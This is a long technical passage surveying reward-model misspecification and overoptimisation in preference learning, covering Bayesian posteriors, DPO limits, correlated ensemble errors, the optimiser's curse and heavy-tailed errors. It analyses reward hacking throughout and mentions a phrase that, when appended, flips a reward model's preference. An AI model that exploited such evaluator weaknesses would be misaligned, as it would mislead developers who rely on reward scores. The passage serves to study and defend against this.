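An error that survives retraining can come from a bias the annotators share, or from a model that cannot represent what people want under any parameter setting. A Bayesian posterior does not account for such an error either, because it only compares the parameter values the model allows, and all of them may be wrong.

### A narrow posterior around the wrong reward

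Consider annotators who favour long answers. In one comparison out of five, they pick the longer answer without reading either. In the others, they follow the Bradley-Terry model with a true reward of 2 per unit of accuracy and nothing for length. If the longer answer leads by a in accuracy, it wins with probability

0.2 + 0.8 · σ(2a).

Suppose developers collect equal numbers of pairs with a = 1, 0 and −1, always with a length difference of 1. They fit a linear reward with one coefficient for accuracy and one for length. Two coefficients cannot match all three percentages, so the model is misspecified.

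| Accuracy of the longer answer | Wins if only true reward counted | Actual wins | Wins in the best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher by 1 | 88.1% | 90.5% | 88.7% |
| Equal | 50.0% | 60.0% | 63.5% |
| Lower by 1 | 11.9% | 29.5% | 27.8% |

The best fit has a coefficient of 1.51 for accuracy and 0.55 for length. With 1,000 comparisons, the posterior standard deviation of the length coefficient is about 0.08, and with 100,000 it is about 0.008. The true value of 0 is therefore 7 standard deviations from the best fit with the smaller dataset and 71 with the larger one.

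Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that when the model excludes the process that generated the data, the posterior concentrates near the allowed distributions with the smallest KL divergence from that process. For preference data, these distributions come from the reward functions with the lowest average cross-entropy loss. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012), they show that the posterior of a misspecified parametric model still approaches a normal distribution, but that its credible sets are not valid confidence sets, so a 95% credible interval may contain even the best-fitting parameter in fewer than 95% of datasets.

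The posterior can have the wrong centre, the wrong width or both. In the length example, only the centre is wrong, and the width is within about 1% of the variation that repeated datasets would produce. When developers split rankings into pairs and treat the pairs as independent, the centre is right but the posterior is too narrow.

*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves similar results for any model with a concave log-likelihood and a log-concave prior, without the usual smoothness assumptions. A Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward and a Gaussian prior has both properties. The theorem also needs the loss to curve in every direction around its minimum, so at least one comparison must test each feature. Neural networks lack this concavity, and their posteriors may behave less simply. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022),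 a review, describes simulations in which the posterior concentrated on a mixture of parameter values instead of the single best one. *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (Wang and Blei) proves that variational posteriors, which are often used in place of exact ones because they take less compute, centre on the same best-fitting value, so this approximation does not avoid the problem.

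Developers could discover the misfit in the table from held-out labels, since the model predicts 63.5% for equally accurate pairs and the labels give 60%. If every annotator instead reads both answers and adds 0.5 to the margin for each unit of length, a linear reward with a length coefficient of 0.5 reproduces every label probability, so the model is not misspecified and passes every held-out test. Its intervals are valid for what the annotators choose, but the true length coefficient is still 0, and more labels from these annotators would not reveal the error.

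### Perfect labels and a policy that cannot express them

The model can also cause errors when the labels are flawless. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) assumes unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. DPO can represent only rewards of the form β · log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and a language model with d parameters cannot produce every pattern of probabilities over all prompts and answers. DPO therefore finds the expressible reward closest to the true one, as measured by a KL divergence that weights each pair by how often it appears in the data.

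Their example has three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are equivalent to 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, t, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1. The reference policy has t = 0, so each answer is equally likely. The implicit rewards, up to a constant, are then βt, −βt and 0, so raising the reward of A lowers that of B by the same amount. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO sets βt close to 1 to match their true margin. This puts A ahead of B by about 2, although B should lead by 1. At β = 10, this lowers the policy's average true reward from 1 to about 0.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would make t negative and raise the average to about 1.02.

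The uncertainty estimate does not reveal the error. Suppose that the data contain 10,000 comparisons of A with C and 10 of A with B. Under the Laplace approximation from the linear case, the estimated margin of A over B is about 2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, but the true value is −1. The reference policy produces all three answers equally often, so none of them is unusual. The posterior is so narrow because of the assumption that A can gain only what B loses, which makes the 10,000 comparisons with C appear to be evidence about B.

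Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a free number to the implicit reward of each training answer. A constraint keeps these numbers from changing the policy that RLHF would reach. In the example, A and B must have the same extra number, while C can have its own. The model can then fit all three true rewards exactly, and t moves to the value that RLHF would produce. Although the data are the same, the margin between A and B now depends only on the ten comparisons that test it, so its standard deviation rises from 0.05 to about 0.7.

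They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gain fits the theory but does not show how much of DPO's shortfall came from misspecification, because the extra variables may help in other ways. The mathematical analysis applies to large β, where the policy stays close to the reference, and the comparison with RLHF assumes the separate reward model has learned the true reward.

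### Splitting the error of an ensemble

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab describe shared error without asking where it came from. They put the scores of J reward models on a common scale and write the score of model j as

r_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y).

Here q is the true quality of the answer, b_j is a constant offset that model j adds to the score of every answer to the prompt, and e_j is the part of model j's error that varies between answers. The models stay fixed, and all averages and variances are over possible answers to one prompt. Each e_j averages zero because b_j includes model j's average error. Like C(x) in the Bradley-Terry loss, the offsets do not affect which answer scores highest, because each is the same for every answer.

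On any one answer, the J errors form a vector. Suppose that two models overrate an answer by 3 and 1. Then

(3, 1) = (2, 2) + (1, −1).

Both entries of the first vector equal the mean error, 2, which remains in the ensemble's average score. The second vector contains each model's deviation from that mean. These deviations cancel in the average but make the models disagree. The two vectors are orthogonal, so either can be large while the other is small.

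To find the variance of the mean error ē, suppose that each model's error has variance σ² and that the average correlation between the errors of two models is ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances:

Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ².

Dividing by J² gives

Var(ē) = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Disagreement is the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. If the models have the same offset for the prompt, this equals the average squared error minus the squared mean error. Its expected value is therefore

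σ² − Var(ē) = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The error left in the mean and the expected disagreement always add up to σ². For five models with σ² = 1, the split is as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.09 |

When the correlation between the models' errors is ρ = 0.9, the typical spread between the models is 0.28, while the typical error of their average is 0.96. With independent errors, the spread is 0.89 and the error is only 0.45. So an ensemble with a wider spread can have a more accurate average. Offsets that differ between models would widen the spread further.

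The last column is the number of models with independent errors whose average would be equally accurate:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

If the errors of J reward models have equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ, averaging the models reduces variance only as much as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models would. At ρ = 0.5, this effective number is 1.67 for 5 models and 1.98 for 100. It approaches 1/ρ as J grows, so at this correlation it never exceeds 2. The formula comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish used it to correct for similar answers from people in the same household or district. It covers only variance. Afrin and Shihab cite a proof by Josef Chen that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all models fail on the same question.

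### Why the scores alone cannot reveal shared error

The variance formula is useful only to someone who knows σ² and ρ, and nobody can calculate these from the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove this in a few lines. Take any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the answers to a prompt. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every model's error:

q' = q + h and e_j' = e_j − h.

Each score is the sum of quality, offset and error, so h cancels and the score stays the same:

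q' + b_j + e_j' = q + h + b_j + e_j − h = r_j.

The new errors still average zero, as the set-up requires. Every error moved by the same amount, so the differences between the models' errors, and therefore their disagreement, have not changed. But the mean error is now ē − h. The original quality and errors produce the same scores as the altered ones. Any statistic calculated from the scores therefore takes the same value in both cases, and we cannot use it to tell which case is real.

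For example, let h be 0.5 for long answers and −0.5 for short ones, and suppose that every reward model scores a long answer 1 point above a short one. These scores are possible both in a world where people do not care about length, so all the models are wrong, and in one where people value the long answer exactly 1 point more, so all the models are right. Neither a different measure of spread nor a thousand more models trained on the same labels would show which world is the real one. Even if a new model disagreed about length, the scores would not show whether it or the others were wrong.

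The proof allows any h, so assumptions that restrict h can weaken its conclusion. CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues that Afrin and Shihab discuss, estimates quality and shared confounders from judges' scores alone, but it must assume a particular structure for how the two combine. If that structure is wrong, the estimates may be too.

### What an outside anchor adds

An anchor is a separate measurement of quality, such as a human rating, a test of whether code runs, or a reward model outside the ensemble. A perfect anchor gives q directly, which rules out every h except zero. Checking an arithmetic answer against the known one comes close, provided that people want only a correct result.

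Most anchors have their own error, η, and give q + η. Measuring a model's error against such an anchor gives e_j − η instead of e_j. Because η is the same for every model, it looks exactly like an error that they all share, and it does not change the disagreement between them. If η is independent of the models' errors and has variance τ², the apparent variance of the mean error is Var(ē) + τ². In a simulation with four models and ρ = 0.5, the true variance of the mean error was 0.625, but the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.621 to 1.626 as τ² rose from 0 to 1.

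A second anchor can remove this excess. Measure the mean error against each anchor, multiply the two results and average over answers:

average of (ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = Var(ē) − average of ēη₂ − average of ēη₁ + average of η₁η₂.

The last three terms vanish if the anchors' errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the models' errors. In the simulation, this estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623 at every noise level.

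Independence is hard to achieve, and without it the estimate can be wrong in either direction. If the anchors share an error that the reward models do not have, the last term is positive and the models look worse than they are. If the anchors share the models' error, that error cancels in each measurement and the models look better than they are. A second group of annotators who also favour long answers would therefore not help find a length bias. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work differently, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge.

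### How many independent models an ensemble contains

Afrin and Shihab audited five public reward models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. An ensemble of four that left out one of the DeBERTa models had an effective size of 1.56 on answers from one small language model and 1.49 on answers from another. These figures imply an average correlation between the models of just over 0.5.

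However, the errors were measured against a single held-out reward model, so some of the shared error may be that model's noise. On answers from the first language model, the variance of the mean error was 1.09 and the average variance of a single model's error was about 1.70. If the held-out model's noise had a variance of 0.5, subtracting 0.5 from both figures would raise the effective size from 1.56 to about 2.0, which is still half the nominal size.

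A separate check casts doubt on learned anchors for open-ended prompts. The scores of two held-out reward models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they cannot both be good measures of quality there. Developers depend most on learned reward models for these prompts.

GSM8K problems have known answers, so they allow a firmer test of whether a better way of combining the models reduces shared error. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one answer was correct for 44 problems. Selecting by the average score of all five reward models gave a correct answer for 12 problems. Five alternatives to the plain average included the lowest of the five scores, an average minus a disagreement penalty, weights based on the error covariance, and CARE. They gave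 correct answers for between 9 and 13 problems, and none differed reliably from the plain average. The test could easily have missed a modest benefit, especially because only about 3% of the generator's answers were correct. Ensembling itself did help a little, as all five models together selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points).

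The paper also offers a certificate, a guaranteed upper limit on the error that selection can exploit, which uses two anchors and does not assume Gaussian errors. On GSM8K, the anchors were the exact answer and a held-out reward model. The median estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but with 80 pairs of answers the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. The certificate was valid but uninformative, because in all 855 combinations of ensemble, selection rule and number of answers, the limit was the largest error that the scoring scale permits. The allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs.

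Larger language models similarly make correlated errors when they act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging how two sentences relate, using items that had each been labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that figure above about 2.6. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

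Kohli compares every judge with the same human majority label. Where people disagree, any error in that label counts against all the judges at once and exaggerates the correlation between their errors. Consistent with this, the effective size was higher, at 2.67, on items where at least 80% of people agreed. But label error cannot be the main explanation for the correlation, because the effective size was only 1.99 on RewardBench, which uses pairwise preferences with a fixed correct choice.

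Choosing models from different companies may not help much. Kohli found that errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than across families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective size to 1.93. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, found a larger family effect, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, perhaps partly because some configurations differed only in their prompt. The 21 configurations still had an effective size of only about 2.6.

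In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for shared companies and, where known, shared architectures.

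A developer who wants an accurate anchor will naturally choose a strong language model, but its errors may resemble those of other strong models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it counted their wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

Kohli, Kim and colleagues, and *SynthAVE* all studied general language models, so the correlations they found do not directly apply to reward models, which are trained on comparisons. Reward models trained on the same preference data have an additional reason to make the same errors, and they may also learn the same superficial cues. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that appending a phrase such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" can reverse a reward model's preference, but it does not measure how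 much different models share this weakness.

### Is shared error epistemic uncertainty?

One argument against calling shared error epistemic is that the standard methods count as epistemic only what more data of the same kind would remove, and shared error survives any amount of such data. Once the posterior has settled on the wrong length coefficient, the mutual information between the next label and the parameters is almost zero. Many statisticians would call the remaining error bias. A practical objection is that a developer cannot penalise a quantity that the models' scores do not reveal.

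However, both errors count as epistemic uncertainty if the term means uncertainty that more data or better assumptions could remove. The developers do not know the true reward, and some changes would bring them closer to it. AuxDPO corrects the error in the three-answer example without new comparisons. Annotators who ignore length would correct the length coefficient, and a test of whether longer answers help users might also correct it.

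Ahdritz and colleagues divide these cases differently because they define epistemic uncertainty by how much preferences vary among inputs that a predictor treats alike. Their definition includes some errors from an overly simple model but excludes a bias that all the annotators share, since a second label for each pair would have the same bias as the first.

The broader definition seems more useful for preference optimisation, because the policy benefits from an overrated answer whatever the cause of the error. A Bayesian model can also incorporate it. In the earlier example, annotators add 0.5 to the margin for each unit of length. Developers who allow for such a bias could give the true length coefficient a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the bias a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The comparisons determine only the sum of the coefficient and the bias, which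 is 0.5. Even with unlimited comparisons, the posterior for the true coefficient has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so the correct value of 0 is within one standard deviation of the mean.

But the width of this posterior depends on what the developers assumed about their annotators. If they had assumed a standard deviation of 0.1 for the bias, the posterior would have a mean of 0.495 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the truth would be 5 standard deviations from the mean. The developers could not tell from the comparisons which assumption was better, and would need evidence from a source without the same bias.

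## What optimising the policy does to reward errors

All the errors described so far are in the reward model before anyone optimises a policy against it. Optimisation makes them matter more through two separate effects. The first is selection, which favours answers with positive errors even if the reward model scores every candidate equally accurately. The second is distribution shift, in which the policy moves towards answers that the comparisons do not cover, where errors in either direction are larger.

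### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a system samples 16 answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. True quality varies between answers with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the scores have a standard deviation of √1.25 = 1.118. Both quality and error are normally distributed with mean zero. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.766, so the average winning score is 1.118 × 1.766 = 1.97.

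True quality accounts for 1/1.25 = 80% of the variance in scores. For normal variables, the same share of any score is real on average, so the winner's true quality is 0.8 × 1.97 = 1.58. Its score overstates its quality by 0.39, although the error averages zero over all answers. If s and e are the standard deviations of quality and error, and κ_n is the average maximum of n standard normal draws, the overstatement is

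κ_n · e² / √(s² + e²).

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They show that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. For three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. It shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their simulation, which changed the figure for gaps of one standard deviation between the options from 0.22 to 0.54.

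Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior by Bayes' rule, which in the example shrinks every score by a factor of 0.8. The winner's adjusted score then averages 1.58, exactly its true quality, but the same answer still wins because the scores keep their order.

When the errors are independent and equally large and all the answers have the same prior mean, allowing for uncertainty shrinks every reward estimate towards that mean by the same factor, so the same answer still scores highest. Under a KL penalty, this shrinkage does change the policy, because multiplying rewards by 0.8 has the same effect as raising the penalty coefficient β by 25%. The policy stays closer to the reference but still favours the same answers.

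Uncertainty that differs between answers can change which one is chosen. Suppose that eight of the 16 candidates are of an unfamiliar kind, for which the error has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5, while true quality varies as before. An unfamiliar answer now has the highest score 86% of the time. The winning score averages 3.29, but the winner's true quality averages 0.84. Choosing only among the familiar answers would raise the average true quality to 1.27. Bayesian shrinkage multiplies familiar scores by 0.8 and unfamiliar ones by 0.2, and choosing by the adjusted scores would raise it to 1.31.

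A reward that is already the correct posterior mean needs no further shrinkage, because every answer's expected quality given the data equals its score, including the answer an optimiser picks. Ordinary reward models have no such guarantee, because developers fit them by maximum likelihood or with a prior chosen for convenience. The right shrinkage factor is also hard to find. Scores with a variance of 1.25 could combine a quality variance of 1 with an error variance of 0.25, or the reverse. The factor would be 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, and, as with shared errors, the two cases cannot be distinguished from the scores alone.

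The same theory does fairly well in a related setting. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. The system scores four rewrites on a small set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. For rewrites kept in the first round, the measured gain on 16 questions exceeded the gain on 600 held-out questions by an average of 9.1 percentage points, and the theory predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, the measured difference was 3.2 points and the predicted difference was 3.8. The predictions were off by several points on individual tasks. The noise came from the small number of questions, not from a learned reward, so the experiment tests only the selection part of the argument.

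### A limit on the overstatement

The formula above requires normal distributions and errors that are independent of quality. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives an upper limit that requires less. Let z₁, …, z_K be the errors of K candidates, measured for the average score of an ensemble after removing any offset common to the prompt. The assumption is that, for some number v and every λ,

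average of e^(λz) ≤ e^(λ²v/2).

A normal error with variance v satisfies this with equality. For any positive λ,

average of max z ≤ (1/λ) · log(average of e^(λ max z))
≤ (1/λ) · log(sum over k of the average of e^(λz_k))
≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum, and the third uses the assumption. Setting λ = √(2 log K / v) makes the last line as small as possible and gives

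average of max z ≤ √(2v · log K).

The selected answer's error cannot exceed the largest error among the candidates, so the limit also applies to the overstatement. The proof does not require these errors to be independent of each other or of quality.

In the example with 16 candidates, v = 0.25 and the limit is 1.18, three times the actual overstatement of 0.39. Part of the gap arises because √(2 log K) is accurate only for large K. At K = 16 it equals 2.35, but the true average maximum is 1.77, so the largest error averages 0.88. The rest arises because good answers also score highly, so the winner is usually not the answer with the largest error. If all 16 answers were equally good, the overstatement would be 0.88.

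Afrin and Shihab also show that the quality lost by not choosing the best candidate is at most twice the first limit. In the example, this limit is 2.35, but the actual loss is 1.77 − 1.58 = 0.19. In their simulations with normal errors, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the loss never exceeded 12% of its limit.

The limit grows slowly with search, increasing by a factor of 1.87 when the number of candidates goes from 16 to 16,000. The best true reward among the candidates grows at a similar rate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves for a linear reward that, among N normally distributed candidates, it also approaches √(2 log N) standard deviations. With independent normal errors, a larger search therefore increases the overstatement but never lowers the true quality of the winner.

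A similar limit holds for policies trained with reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues use an entropy inequality to show that a policy at KL divergence K from the reference can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation σ by at most σ√(2K). They apply this bound to true quality, but it also holds for reward error if the error is normally distributed, in which case a small KL divergence would keep the average error small.

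### When a few errors are enormous

That guarantee depends on extreme errors being very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward's error is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true quality is light-tailed, those policies are hardly better than the reference policy.

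The construction raises the probability of answers whose error exceeds t to c/t, for some constant c. The average error then rises by roughly c or more. The KL cost is about

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(error > t)].

For a normal error, the logarithm grows like t², so the penalty grows with t. For an exponential tail, the logarithm grows like t and the penalty levels off. For a heavier tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t and the penalty falls towards zero.

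Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. Under the reference policy, one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000, and those errors average 1,500. An otherwise identical policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand has an average error about 1.5 higher, at a KL divergence of 0.013. If the error were normal with the same standard deviation, 0.87, its average could rise by at most 0.14 at that divergence.

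A KL penalty does not remove the problem, because the policy can gain reward with almost no increase in KL divergence. The formula π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β) also stops defining a policy, because the average of exp(r/β) under the reference is infinite for every β. However, the theorem proves only that bad policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome would depend on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would rise together, in which case quality could improve.

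Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. In the normal example, weighting the reference policy by exp(r/β) raises average quality by s²/β and the average error by e²/β. At β = 1, quality rises by 1 and the error by 0.25, and at β = 0.5 both increases double. Real improvement makes up 80% of the rise in the score at every β.

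To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues measured the rewards that two open reward models gave to random text and to text from a language model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the tests measured rewards, not errors. A stronger search might also find sequences that raise the average reward more, and newer reward models could behave differently.

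### When errors depend on quality

Light tails alone do not make optimisation safe. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of quality. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for answers with quality between −1 and 1, and zero for all other answers. A very high score almost always comes from a mediocre answer with a large error, because exceptionally good answers are much rarer. They state in a footnote that the average quality of answers above a score threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The correct limit is 1, because answers with quality near 1 need slightly smaller errors to pass the threshold. Their conclusion still holds, because average quality stays bounded as the threshold rises.

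This counterexample limits the gain from optimisation. For true quality to fall below what less optimisation would give, high scores must go with low quality. Suppose that the reward model is exactly right about ordinary answers, whose quality is standard normal. One answer in 1,000 contains a trick that the reward model scores at 5, although its true quality is −2. Best-of-n selection from the reference policy then gives these averages:

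| Candidates | KL divergence formula | Chance that a trick answer wins | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 2% | 1.82 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% | 2.74 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 4.35 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | nearly 100% | 5.00 | −2.00 |

The score rises throughout, while quality rises and then collapses. No error exceeds 7, so the tail of the error distribution is as light as possible. Selection alone causes the collapse here, because every candidate comes from the unchanged reference policy.

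The example also shows why the variance of the error cannot replace v in the limit above. The variance is about 0.05, which would give a limit of 0.82 for 1,000 candidates, but the actual overstatement is 4.43. The smallest v that satisfies the assumption is about 3.5, which gives a valid limit of 7.0. A developer who estimated v from the variance of a few hundred errors would probably be far too confident.

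### Answers that the comparisons do not cover

A coverage coefficient limits how much less accurate a reward model can be on the policy's answers than on its training data. Let μ(y | x) be the probability of answer y to prompt x in the comparison data, and define

C_π = average of π(y | x) / μ(y | x) over the policy's own answers.

The coefficient is 1 if the policy matches the data, and infinite if the policy gives answers that could never appear in them. Rewriting an average over π as an average over μ, weighted by π/μ, and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

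average size of the error under π ≤ √C_π · (root-mean-square error under μ).

So the error that remains after training can be up to √C_π times larger on the policy's answers. This error excludes any offset shared by all answers to a prompt.

For best-of-n selection from μ without tied scores, C_π = n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. At n = 1,000, C_π is about 500 and the multiplier is 22. The multiplier grows much faster than √(2 log n) because the coverage bound makes no assumption about the shape of the error. It has to cover the case where all the error is in the answers the policy now favours, as in the trick example.

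The KL divergence from μ can never exceed log C_π, so good coverage implies a small divergence, but a small divergence does not imply good coverage. Suppose an answer appears in the data with probability one in a billion, and a policy gives it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves like μ. The KL divergence is only 0.15, while C_π is about 100,000. If the reward model overrates that answer by 100, this adds just 0.00001 to the mean squared error on the data, which no validation set would detect, but it adds 1 to the policy's average error. A small KL divergence limits the average change in log-probability, not the change for each answer, so it does not guarantee a small error everywhere.

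Developers usually measure a policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, which may not have generated the answers in the comparison data. If other language models generated them, the data could cover the policy's answers poorly even when its KL divergence is zero.

For language models, ratios for exact texts are too strict, because nearly every long answer is new. A useful measure has to account for how the reward model generalises. In the linear case with a negligible prior, the factor √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ) from the earlier bound on margin errors is such a measure. It multiplies the root-mean-square margin error on the comparisons.

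In the earlier dataset with 1,000 comparisons that test accuracy and 10 that test length, the factor is about 1 for a difference of 1 in accuracy and about 40 for a difference of 4 in length. A typical margin error of 0.05 on the comparisons would therefore allow an error of up to 2 if the policy learned to write answers 4 units longer. The factor can be small for an answer that did not appear in the data, but only if the features that distinguish it did.

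This last bound assumes that some linear reward is correct. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows with a constructed example that misspecification can make a shift more damaging. A linear model that is accurate and calibrated on past data predicts that more of a treatment is always better, so optimisation chooses the maximum, where the real benefit is zero. The past data contain few cases near the maximum, so the model's overall accuracy does not reveal the error. Random assignment of past treatments and testing on separate data do not help either.

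Selection and shift interact during training. As reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, the policy can reach answers that it would practically never have produced before, where errors are larger, and selection then acts on those errors. Afrin and Shihab extend their limit to candidates chosen in response to earlier scores, but only if the same condition on the errors holds at every step, given everything that came before. They do not claim that this covers ordinary policy training.

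### The measured curves

The classic measurements come from the gold-reward experiments of Gao and colleagues. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they summarised the gold reward by two fitted curves:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d), and reinforcement learning: d(a − b · log d).

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall, and the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b).

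Independent normal errors explain the rise. Under the KL-optimal policy, the average true quality in the earlier example is

√2 · s² / √(s² + e²) · d,

which grows with the square root of the KL divergence. This corresponds to a curve with b = 0, so nothing in the theory of independent normal errors produces the downturn. The same theory also predicts that a constant share of the score's rise is real, whereas the fitted curves imply that this share falls as optimisation continues.

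Kwa and colleagues noticed this conflict with their own theorem. They think that errors in real reward models depend on quality, so that policies optimised for high error activate features people dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors. A fall in true quality does not show which explanation is right. It also does not show whether selection or shift caused the fall, because in the trick example true quality falls without any change in the candidates.

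Aouad and colleagues have since derived how the possible gain depends on the amount of data. They assume a large set of answers with independent normal qualities of standard deviation σ, and suppose that each answer is relevant to a prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit comes from the entropy inequality and the second from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to a given prompt. The policy has no information about any other answer, so it can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones. Noisy labels do not change the upper limit. If p = 1, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the second limit by 37%.

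They tested the dependence on M by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and training proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A line in log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two apart, and it fitted slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √log M had a clearer advantage. This is good evidence of strongly diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

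The theory predicts that true quality rises and then plateaus, rather than falling, as optimisation continues. The proxy in the proof is a reward model with perfect Bayesian shrinkage. Its score is the posterior mean of true quality, so its average score equals the policy's expected quality however far optimisation goes. If optimising a real reward model lowers true quality, its scores cannot be posterior means under a correct prior and model, so the fall is evidence about the reward model and not just about the strength of the optimiser.

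Direct methods such as DPO show a similar pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and that the fall often began before training had gone through the comparisons once.

Poor coverage is one explanation. Suppose a reference policy gives three answers with equal probability and the data compare only the first two. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of those two answers' probabilities. A policy that gives the three answers 95%, 4.75% and 0.25% of the time has a ratio of 20, and so does one that gives them 2%, 0.1% and 97.9% of the time. The two policies have the same loss, although the second almost always gives the answer missing from the data. Its implicit reward for that answer is high without any evidence. In a real language model, shared parameters determine which answers get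 the remaining probability, and the comparisons may provide little evidence about whether those answers are good.

Studies of newer evaluators have not yet tested the theory better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that quality, as measured by a gold evaluator, rises with the size of both the policy and the generative judge that supplies its reward. But the fit uses six coefficients for 16 configurations, and the same gold evaluator was used to select the checkpoints, so the paper does not claim a universal law. It also does not use its earlier fits against KL divergence as quantitative evidence, because the processing of the horizontal coordinates could not be fully reconstructed.

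The existing theory therefore explains the square-root rise, the slow benefit of more comparisons, and how a downturn can happen. Predicting where the downturn begins would require knowing how the errors vary with true quality and how large they are on answers outside the data. A fitted value of b combines these two unknowns, so reward models with quite different errors could have the same curve.

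## Penalising uncertainty, ignoring it or seeking it out

A policy's average true reward is a weighted sum of its answers' rewards, and the weights are the policy's probabilities. When the rewards are uncertain, the expected value of that sum for a prompt x is

sum over y of π(y | x) · E[r(x, y)],

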